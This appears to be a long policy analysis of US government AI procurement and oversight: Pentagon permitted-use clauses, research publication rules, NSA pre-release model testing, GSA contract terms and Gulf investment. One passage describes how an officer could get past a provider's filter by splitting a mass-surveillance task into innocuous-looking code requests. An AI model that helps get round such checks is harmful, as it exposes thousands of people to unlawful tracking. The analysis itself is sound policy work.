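Suppose the intelligence staff of a military command buy a month of phone locations from a data broker. The file gives the position of 5 million phones in one American state every 15 minutes, which comes to 14.4 billion positions. It contains device numbers but no names. An officer wants to know who has been spending time near a naval base, so he asks the model to find the phones that were there, work out where each one stays at night, and match the addresses to names in other bought records. The search identifies 4,000 people, nearly all of them American.

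The law is unsettled on whether the government needs a warrant to buy location records, which helps an officer who wants to buy them without one. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data that anyone can buy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says the government can buy such records without a warrant, but he objects to the practice.

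| Clause | Is the search allowed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on mass domestic surveillance | Probably not | Bought data on Americans is Amodei's own example, but someone must decide whether this search is "mass" |
| "Any lawful use" | Yes, if the government's lawyers approve | The clause adds nothing to the law |
| OpenAI's wording of February | Probably | It covers only "private information" and "unconstrained" monitoring |
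| OpenAI's wording of March | Probably not | It names commercially acquired data |
| Google's wording, as reported | Probably | A statement of what the parties intend may not bind the Pentagon |

The March wording is less certain to apply if the officer says he is looking for one foreign agent, because he can argue that he isn't deliberately tracking the Americans in the file. A ban on mass surveillance handles this case better because it depends on the scale of the search rather than its purpose.

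OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's on tracking a single American with bought data. Anthropic's limit is on mass surveillance, so it would allow an official to follow one person for a month if that is lawful. OpenAI's amended clause, read literally, forbids deliberately using bought data to track any American.

A filter might catch the search if the officer uploads the file, because the coordinates show that the phones are in the United States. But he could ask the model only to write a program that groups positions by place and hour, which would look like an ordinary programming task, and then run the program on another computer. A cleared engineer working alongside the command's staff might know what the program was for, but OpenAI has not said whether its engineers must report such uses or to whom.

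Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have parted over the analysis of bulk data on Americans. The Atlantic reported that the deal fell apart after the Pentagon offered to drop some of the wording Anthropic disliked but still wanted to analyse such data.

### Should elected officials or companies set the limits?

The Pentagon's side has a serious democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company. In the June memorandum, the White House bases public trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. There is also a practical argument that if each developer wrote its own rules, a commander would have to remember which model would help with which task, and a company might change its mind during an operation. OpenAI accepts part of the Pentagon's case. It said in July that companies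 should help inform decisions on national security, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

This is a good reason to stop a developer from interfering in an operation, which Amodei says he never wanted to do, but a much weaker reason to reject limits that both sides agree on beforehand. A company that declines to sell a model for some purpose leaves elected officials free to buy another one, and Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors. His refusal would come close to a veto only if nobody else could do the work. That was a concern in February, when Claude was one of the few models on classified systems, but it has been much less of one since May, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies.

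It also matters which officials set the limits. Hegseth introduced "any lawful use" in a memorandum, without a vote in Congress, and senators have since had to ask what the agreements say. An agency that writes its own policy, interprets it in secret and can waive it at a monthly meeting is under weaker democratic control than the argument assumes, even though Hegseth was appointed by an elected president and answers to him. Company limits have a similar weakness, because the public cannot read most of them either. After the amendment, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that people's safety should not depend on trusting either AI companies or intelligence agencies, TechRadar reported.

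Amodei's claim that the law lags behind AI is convincing on surveillance. American law mostly restricts how the government collects information, and puts far fewer limits on what it may work out from information it has bought. In the past, the labour this analysis required gave people some protection. If identifying each person near the naval base took an analyst 15 minutes, 4,000 people would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. A model might do it in an afternoon. AI is only part of the cause, because ordinary software could already have found the phones and the addresses. But a model can write that software on request and read the untidy records that connect an address to a person. The June memorandum does not restrict such analysis when it is lawful, because it bans only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance.

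However, in April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, and the Senate never voted on it. A bill that stalls in one chamber is not a decision in favour of the practice, and no law obliges a company to help with everything that is legal. These are replies to an argument that a defender of the Pentagon can make, that the legislature has considered the practice and left it legal, so a company has no business banning it.

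Reliability is the better argument for restricting the model's use in weapons. In the Vals tests, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and civilians. On satellite photographs of Minab, in Iran, it marked a school as a military target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". They support Amodei's doubts about the reliability of his own company's models, although the tests used a general-purpose model with a one-line instruction, which a weapon that had passed military testing would not.

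A ban based on a model's unreliability should say what would end it, such as meeting a maximum error rate in a test that both sides accept, because reliability can improve. Some people would want to keep a human decision even then. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) links the protection of democracy to keeping a person in the "kill chain", the decisions that lead up to a lethal strike. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, and a government that wanted to turn its weapons on its own citizens would need many soldiers to agree.

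A ban on surveillance could likewise end when Congress passes a law on purchased data. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A law would bind every agency and supplier. It would also apply when an agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer could see or stop a breach.

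## Research freedom: publication, choice of topics and government testing

Permitted-use clauses apply to a finished model, but a provider can also affect the research behind it by deciding which projects to fund, approving or blocking papers, or asking to see a model before release. A provider may have only one of these powers. For example, the Pentagon can choose every topic in a research programme and still let the researchers publish freely. The NSA can examine a model whose development it did not fund.

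### Who can block a paper

In the early 1980s US officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which largely favoured openness. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should decide this before it awards the money. It cannot restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for the restriction.

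The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it does little for a company building a commercial model. The Pentagon's 2010 definition covers basic research by universities or companies, but applied research only when a university does it on campus. The directive is presidential policy rather than law, so a later president could withdraw it.

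Many defence contracts contain a stricter rule, a standard clause called "Disclosure of Information". In its 2016 version, the contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract unless one of these conditions holds:

- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, has approved the release in writing.
- The information is already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research and involves no protected defence information.

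Suppose a university team studies why image-recognition models fail in fog. With a grant for fundamental research, it can send its paper to a conference without asking anyone. If it does the same work as a subcontractor to a drone manufacturer, the clause normally applies to the team too. It must then request approval at least 10 business days before publication, but the clause sets no deadline for the answer. The team could avoid this by getting written confirmation that the third exception applies before it signs the subcontract.

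American export rules exempt work that researchers intend to publish, but a university project can lose the exemption if its sponsor has the right to veto publication. The team might then need a licence to show technology on the control list to a foreign student in its own laboratory.

| Arrangement | Who can block publication | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for unclassified fundamental research | Normally nobody, unless a statute applies | Publish |
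| Contract with the disclosure clause | The contracting officer | Ask again with the sensitive parts removed |
| Other transaction agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Use whatever procedure the agreement sets |
| Classified work | The agency that classified it | Ask for a declassification review |

The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are other transaction agreements, so the standard clause applies only if the parties chose to include it.

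Only people with clearances and a need to know can read classified research, which rules out ordinary peer review, and disclosing it can be a crime. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A developer's private research therefore doesn't become secret just because it is dangerous, although separate laws cover nuclear weapons data and some patent applications. However, if an agency runs a secret test on the developer's model, it can classify the result. The developer might then have to omit the government's most important finding about the model from its safety report.

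### How much funders steer research

A funder can influence research without reading any papers, because researchers need money and some topics attract more of it. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) studies how the Pentagon describes the AI research it wants. It examines Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, mainly those for AI researchers, and looks more closely at a group of calls on battlefield uses from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

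Many of the calls that described themselves as basic research also had a military purpose. The study also found that calls repeatedly praise recent progress and then name a remaining problem, which justifies the next round of funding. Widder and his co-authors conclude that agencies and academics recruit each other, with agencies getting expertise and academics getting money, and that the label "basic research" lets the academics avoid thinking about what the work is for.

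This is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted and how it presented those aims, but not of how far the calls changed anyone's research, because a study of calls does not track the people who answered them. For example, a researcher who already works on robot navigation can add a paragraph about supply convoys to a proposal and carry on as before.

To measure how military funding affects researchers' choice of topics, a study has to estimate what they would have worked on without the money. Suppose 60% of papers by holders of military grants concern autonomous systems, compared with 30% of other AI papers. Much of that gap could exist because people already working on autonomy apply for military grants. A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If both groups devoted 50% of their papers to autonomy before the competition, and the winners then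 rose to 58% and the losers to 53%, the award itself added about 5 points. The funding's total influence could be larger, since some losers may also have changed direction in order to apply.

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of US Air Force competition for awards to small companies. In some, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, and in others it let companies propose their own ideas. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and further military business outside the award programme, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. This suggests that a military funder can get useful technology without dictating the topic. The study covers companies in many fields and measures business results, so it does not show how free the winners felt.

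In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers studied how medical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction took a lot of funding. AI researchers may change topics more easily, since many of their methods work on several kinds of problem. They also depend on expensive computers, so a funder that supplies these has more influence over them.

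Losing public money does not necessarily make researchers freer. Babina and colleagues found in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023) that cuts in federal funding led American university researchers to publish less and patent more, apparently because private money replaced the federal money. An AI laboratory that replaces a Pentagon grant with one from a technology company may find its research shaped by commercial aims instead of military ones.

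Defence money is probably too small to change much at the largest developers. The $2 million that the Pentagon had committed under OpenAI's agreement by March 2026 would not redirect a company of that size. The military test datasets that came with the July 2025 agreements could have more effect, because engineers tend to improve whatever they can measure. If OpenAI ran a Pentagon benchmark on every new model, a drop in the score would give its engineers a reason to fix the model, even if no ordinary customer had noticed a problem.

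### Executive Order 14409

Money plays less of a role in the US government's request to see models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had done so since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that they had renegotiated their agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

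On 2 June, President Trump gave the NSA the central role in government testing. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials.

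A developer can then choose to take part in these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, though some news reports say they come before public release. If a developer used the whole period and then gave hospitals and banks two weeks to prepare, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did. The developer could shorten this wait by finishing its own tests during the same weeks.

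Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, an adviser who reportedly opposed the draft, said the shorter period let companies comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). That is plausible if the model is finished and the company would have spent a month preparing the launch anyway, but a company trying to release a few days before a competitor would probably still consider it a delay.

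The order rules out using its testing provisions to create a licence or approval requirement for new models, and a developer can legally refuse to take part. But the order leaves the government's other powers in place, and a developer may worry about the consequences of refusing. Export restrictions took two Anthropic models off the market in June, and a developer that remembers this may find even a full month of co-operation attractive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

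Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer can decline the program but not the label. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a nervous customer or an export official might treat it as a warning. It would be hard for the developer to contest the label, because the test is secret and the NSA does not have to share its assessment.

### What the NSA wants to see

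In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government machines or getting access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model.

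A developer can close a login to its own servers after 30 days, but it has to trust the agency to delete a copy of its model from government machines. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer would need a separate agreement to secure those protections. The Congressional Research Service also warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and that participants may face closer questions about their training data and model design.

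The New York Times reported that the NSA was experimenting with a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. That work gives NSA staff the expertise to judge a dangerous hacking tool. But the agency could also use any new attack method it finds while testing a model, so the developer needs to know whether testers must report flaws or may keep them for operations.

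Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. If this includes the developer's own employees, they could have to stop experimenting with their newest model for up to a month. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, which would reduce the disruption to research.

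The framework excludes open-weight models and, Axios reports, explicitly does not restrict them after release. The exemption is odd because testing before release is more valuable for open models, whose weights nobody can recall once they are published. If someone discovers a problem in a hosted model, OpenAI can still add a filter. The exemption is easier to defend if closed models remain ahead, because the government can test them to learn roughly what open models will be able to do some months later. Anyone can also test an open model after its release. This defense gets weaker as the gap closes, and judging by Zhipu's newest model, the gap already seems small in cyberattacks.

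### Arguments over secrecy

The order makes the benchmark classified but does not require the rest of the framework to be kept secret. Even so, a White House official told Axios that the administration would not share something with the whole world merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

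There is a good reason to keep the test problems secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed benchmarks for cyberattacks could help attackers assess and improve their systems. A developer that knew the threshold might also train its model to score just below it. A columnist at Semafor says the main purpose is to give the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts that officials are hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

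None of this explains why the government should hide the procedure, since publishing how long a review lasts, or what qualifies a bank as a trusted partner, would not help anyone hack. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, also criticised the hidden criteria.

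Smaller developers complain of unequal access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, while companies that officials did not invite to the August meeting could not find out what was in it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. The early partners could also gain, since a security company that tried a new model weeks before its competitors could have a product ready on the day of release.

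The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check how the government tests models without publishing the test. The NSA's director now helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the standard, since they have secure buildings and suitable staff and take no money from AI developers. The government's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners. Because the centres depend on Pentagon funding, they would be less independent of the NSA than of OpenAI, but they could still catch technical mistakes that nobody outside the government can see now.

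The public learns less from government tests than it did before the order. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had previously published its comparisons of DeepSeek's models with American ones. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to allow publication as far as possible, because other researchers build on the results and businesses use them to avoid unsafe models.

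By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, and it was still not publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

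Private auditors may fill part of the gap. The companies that signed September's White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). But a company can limit what its auditor sees or replace it, so the auditor's freedom to publish would depend on the contract.

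### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and also runs a separate fund for outside researchers, the Alignment Project. It launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients get computing time. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects.

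The institute influences the choice of topics by publishing a list of research problems, in fields from computational complexity to cognitive science. Applicants propose their own approaches. Researchers stay at their universities or companies and do not need to join a classified programme or hand over an unreleased model.

Some of the money comes from companies with an interest in the results. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the enlarged fund, and said this would not change how the institute selects projects. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. A donor without a vote can still have some influence, since the institute may hesitate to fund work that would embarrass a company it hopes will give again. The institute can reduce this risk by choosing projects before it accepts a new donation, as it seems to have done with OpenAI's.

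The British government's model grant agreement is the best general guide to ownership and publication, though an individual award can depart from it. Under its terms, the recipient owns what it creates, and the government gets a free and irrevocable licence to use those creations for the funded work and other projects. The recipient cannot spend the grant on lobbying. A researcher could therefore publish evidence that a safety method fails, but would have to find other money to campaign for a law against relying on that method.

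A researcher should read the award's publicity clause carefully, because some grant templates, written with charities in mind, require the funder's consent before the recipient publishes anything that mentions the project. This is a minor nuisance for a charity's leaflet, but it would give the funder a veto over scientific papers, much like the one in the Pentagon's disclosure clause. Adding a sentence that exempts research papers, and gives the funder at most a short period to comment on them, would remove the problem.

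## Ownership of the results, shares and voting rights

Britain's grants for AI safety research and the Pentagon's standard software terms both leave ownership with the developer. Under the Pentagon's terms, what the government may do with the software depends on who paid for it. Since October 2026, civilian agencies have used a new purchasing clause to claim ownership of AI work that a company does specially for them. Governments can also buy shares in a developer, which may give them voting or veto rights over the whole company.

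### What the Pentagon may do with software it helped pay for

Under the Pentagon's standard clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), the government receives a free, irrevocable licence with one of these sets of rights:

- Unlimited rights, if the government paid for all the development. It can use, change or publish the software for any purpose and let others do the same.
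- Government purpose rights, if both sides paid. The government can use the software freely itself and pass it to other companies for government work, but those companies cannot sell it commercially.
- Restricted rights, if the company paid for everything. The government can run a program on one computer at a time unless the contract permits more, and can keep backups and alter its copy.

The clause does not cover commercial software, for which the Pentagon normally accepts the developer's standard customer licence as far as federal law allows. A product still counts as commercial after a "minor modification", which includes the kinds of changes companies customarily make for private customers. Several developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so they can reasonably argue that a model fine-tuned for the Pentagon is still commercial. The Pentagon could reply that training a model on secret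 intelligence reports goes well beyond the usual service.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to read aircraft maintenance records, and the work does not count as commercial. It costs $10 million, of which the company pays 70% and the Pentagon 30%. The Pentagon's rights depend on how the two sides spent the money, not on the percentages. It would get the same rights if it had paid 1% or 99%.

| How the money was spent | What the Pentagon gets |
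|---|---|
| Both paid for a single fine-tuned model | Government purpose rights for five years, then unlimited rights |
| The company paid for one separable part and the Pentagon for another | Restricted rights in the company's part, unlimited rights in its own |
| The Pentagon agreed a fixed price of $3 million and the company overspent by $7 million | Probably unlimited rights in the whole model |

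Officials should decide who paid "at the lowest practicable level", which means assessing each part of the software separately where they can. Engineers can fine-tune a model by changing all its weights, which leaves no separate part to assess. They can also train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works with an unchanged base model. If the Pentagon pays only for the adapter, the company has a good case for keeping stronger rights in the base model.

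A company that sees its overspending on a fixed-price contract as an investment could be surprised, because the clause excludes development costs above the agreed price when determining who paid. For its $7 million to count, the company would have to use it to fund a distinct share of the work outside the government contract.

The five years of government purpose rights start when the contract is signed. If the company signs in March 2027 and delivers in September 2028, the period ends in March 2032, three and a half years after delivery. A companion rule, *Government rights*, then allows the Pentagon to let other companies sell the software. The rule also directs officials to negotiate a longer period if the company needs more time to bring the software to market. Because five years is a long time for an AI model, a company may worry more about the early years, when a competitor could receive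 the weights for a government project under a nondisclosure agreement.

None of this applies under an other transaction agreement unless the parties include it. The company could keep the fine-tuned model and license the Pentagon to run it on certain networks until the agreement ends. Or the Pentagon could insist on a copy of the weights that it may keep using if the company withdraws. Ordinary contracts also allow special licences, but these must give the government at least restricted rights. Other transaction agreements have no such minimum, which helps a developer that the Pentagon badly wants.

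### Are weights software or data?

The clause defines software and databases separately, and neither definition mentions model weights. It defines a database as a collection of recorded data that a computer can process, which describes a file of weights quite well. But its definition of software includes algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate a program. Lawyers could argue that this also covers weights, because they largely determine what a model does and the program that runs them is of little use alone.

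In the 70/30 case, it matters little whether the weights are software or technical data, because the Pentagon's rules on technical data also provide government purpose rights after mixed funding. It matters more if the company paid for everything. Kimi K3, for example, is too big for a typical eight-chip server. If the weights are software, the one-computer rule would stop the Pentagon from running a model of that size unless the contract said otherwise. If they are technical data, the Pentagon could generally use them throughout the government but not pass them to outside companies.

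When a company reuses software, the government keeps its rights in the unchanged parts. This rule is easy to apply when programmers add a few files to an old program, but training a model further to produce a later version may change every weight slightly, which makes it hard to identify any unchanged part. The two sides can avoid most of these arguments by naming the weights in the contract and stating which later versions it covers.

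### The General Services Administration's clause

On 28 September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, issued a clause on large language models. It took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and officials can add it to existing contracts. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is a "class deviation", which stays in force until the agency withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking.

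The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. It would cover a chatbot for staff who process benefit claims, but not normally a construction company's use of a chatbot for its own paperwork.

The government owns its data and any "custom developments" a contractor makes specifically for it, while the contractor keeps its earlier intellectual property and the underlying model, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If a civilian agency bought the fine-tuned maintenance model under this clause, it would probably own the custom part even though the company had paid 70% of the cost. The company would also have to delete the fine-tuned weights from its systems when the contract ended, unless the contracting officer directed otherwise, according to Legal 500.

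Owning the custom part may be worth less to the agency than it expects. An adapter does not work without the base model, which the developer still owns. Unless the agency had negotiated a licence for the base model that outlasts the contract, it would own a file it could not use after the contract ended, and the developer could charge a high price for a new licence.

The portability rules require contractors to help the agency export its data in open formats and to avoid restrictions that seriously hinder a move to another service. The agency could then fine-tune a competitor's model on the same examples, though it would have to pay for the training again.

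Contractors may not use government data to train or improve models for other customers or purposes without express permission. But Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that they can keep "general capability gains" that do not reveal or derive from the data. If engineers fine-tuning a model for the benefits office find that a shorter training run works better, they can use that discovery for other customers, but not the office's claims files. Harder cases will arise when a contractor learns from how staff use a model. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a new term, "government usage context", for records that would reveal how the government works or what its priorities are.

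The clause also requires several warnings:

- A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model.
- If a change materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or truthfulness, or increases its bias, the contractor has seven days to report it.
- When a model's provider announces that it will retire the model, the contractor has five business days to tell the agency.

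A contractor that resells another company's model depends on that company for this information. In criticising an earlier draft of the clause, the law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI through a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. The final clause asks contractors for "best efforts" in vetting their AI subcontractors, but the contractors are still responsible for carrying out the clause.

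Contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet foreign requirements. The literal wording includes changes a developer makes to comply with the EU's AI Act. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control rules down to suppliers of fully open models, whose code and training data are public along with the weights. Switzerland's Apertus may qualify, but Kimi K3 does not, since Moonshot released the weights without the data. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had complained that such duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who often cannot tell who uses their models.

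### What happened to "any lawful use" in the civilian clause

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, the week after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) links the timing to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of a company's "discretionary policies".

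GSA added that this did not require a company to retrain its model or change the weights. A developer would therefore have had to switch off filters that enforced its own policy, but could probably have kept refusals it had trained into the model.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft omitted both provisions. The licence now covered only the contract's purposes and scope of work, and only features that the company sold commercially. Detailed accounts of the final clause by Mondaq, Legal 500 and FedScoop do not mention either provision returning, so GSA has almost certainly dropped the wording that the Pentagon still uses.

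| Matter | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any AI that a contractor supplies or uses under the contract | Language models that are a material feature of the purchase and handle government data |
| Licence to use the model | "Any lawful Government purpose" | A licence to use the model; the June draft limited it to the contract's purposes |
| Refusals under company policy | Forbidden | Apparently no longer forbidden |
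| Custom work | Government owns it | Government still owns it, with clearer protection for the contractor's existing products |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors maximise their use of American systems and disclose foreign modifications |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

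The final clause still overrides a company's terms of service if the two conflict. If a contract asks for a use that the developer's policy forbids, the developer should object before signing, because it may not be able to rely on its policy later.

Outside groups mostly preferred the final version, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, still objected that the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term people may define very differently.

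### Gulf money in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund, has invested in OpenAI since October 2024. Anthropic named MGX as a lead investor in its $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's September 2025 round. Both funds also invested in xAI, as did Oman's sovereign fund. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and received SpaceX shares in exchange.

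The funds' exact stakes are mostly undisclosed but probably small. The merger reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so $3 billion was about 0.24% of the combined company.

Holdings of that size carry little voting power, and the companies' structures reduce it further. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business. Anthropic set up a trust to elect a majority of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Elon Musk held about 79% of SpaceX's votes with 42% of its equity, according to filings before the merger. By early 2026, none of the three developers had announced a board seat for a Gulf fund. Large private investors usually receive regular financial accounts, but the companies have not published what else these funds are allowed to see.

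American law also encourages foreign funds to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign investment in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or observer, non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. Access to the company's ordinary financial accounts does not trigger a review.

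A fund without voting rights can still influence a developer that needs more money. Emirati funds, for example, could influence OpenAI by staying out of its next funding round. If a developer wants to raise $20 billion and a fund withdraws an offer of $5 billion, the developer has to find a quarter of the money elsewhere, perhaps at a lower share price.

Dario Amodei described this danger in a memo to Anthropic's staff that Wired published in July 2025. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, but was now seeking investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei admitted that accepting the money would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the Middle East could provide $100 billion or more, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers without some of it. He wrote that "No bad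 person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Amodei was willing to accept investment that gave the investor no control. He still opposed large data centres in the region, because they would give authoritarian governments control of part of the supply chain for a very powerful technology. He also conceded that the prospect of future investment could give the funds some "soft power". He argued that Anthropic should take whatever investment it could get without other conditions, and refuse if the funds asked for more.

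Critics called this hypocritical, since Amodei had publicly argued that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI. He had expected the charge, and answered that a company can support a universal ban on something and still reluctantly do it if the ban fails and its competitors go ahead. That is a fair defence against inconsistency, but a company could use it to excuse copying almost anything a competitor does, including building the data centres he opposed.

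His distinction between shares and data centres is stronger. The host of Stargate UAE could cut off a cluster's electricity, which a shareholder with 1% cannot do. But his answer to soft power depends on Anthropic being willing to lose billions of dollars when it needs them. A stock-market listing would help, because a company that can sell shares to the public depends less on any one fund.

### State shares in Intel and Chinese companies

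A government's influence over a company has little to do with the size of its shareholding.

| Shareholder and company | Size of holding | Board seat | Special rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Intel, a chip maker | 9.9% in August 2025 | None | Can buy another 5% if Intel's share of its factory business falls below 51% |
| United States in US Steel | One "golden share" with no claim on profits | One director | Veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters |
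| Chinese state investors in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary | 1% | One of three directors | A reported say over content |

The United States agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that Intel had won but not yet received. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the agreement, so the government got them for almost $1.9 billion less than their market value.

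The government changed the terms of the grants after Intel had already spent heavily on factories. This looks like hold-up, in which one party demands better terms once the other has made an investment it can't recover. In exchange for the new terms, the government dropped profit-sharing and repayment conditions on $2.2 billion it had already paid.

The government's Intel shares give it few rights of control. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters and gave up any special right to information. But President Trump had put pressure on the company without owning shares, demanding the chief executive's resignation two weeks before the deal. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could harm its sales abroad.

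China uses small shareholdings to gain influence over companies rather than to make a profit. State investors, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, have bought about 1% of subsidiaries of ByteDance, Alibaba and Weibo. A 1% stake earns little, but a director appointed by the investor can attend meetings and object before the company acts. ByteDance has said that its arrangement concerns media licences in China and does not affect its business elsewhere. The American government's share in US Steel is the closer parallel, because it also gives the government control without a large financial stake.

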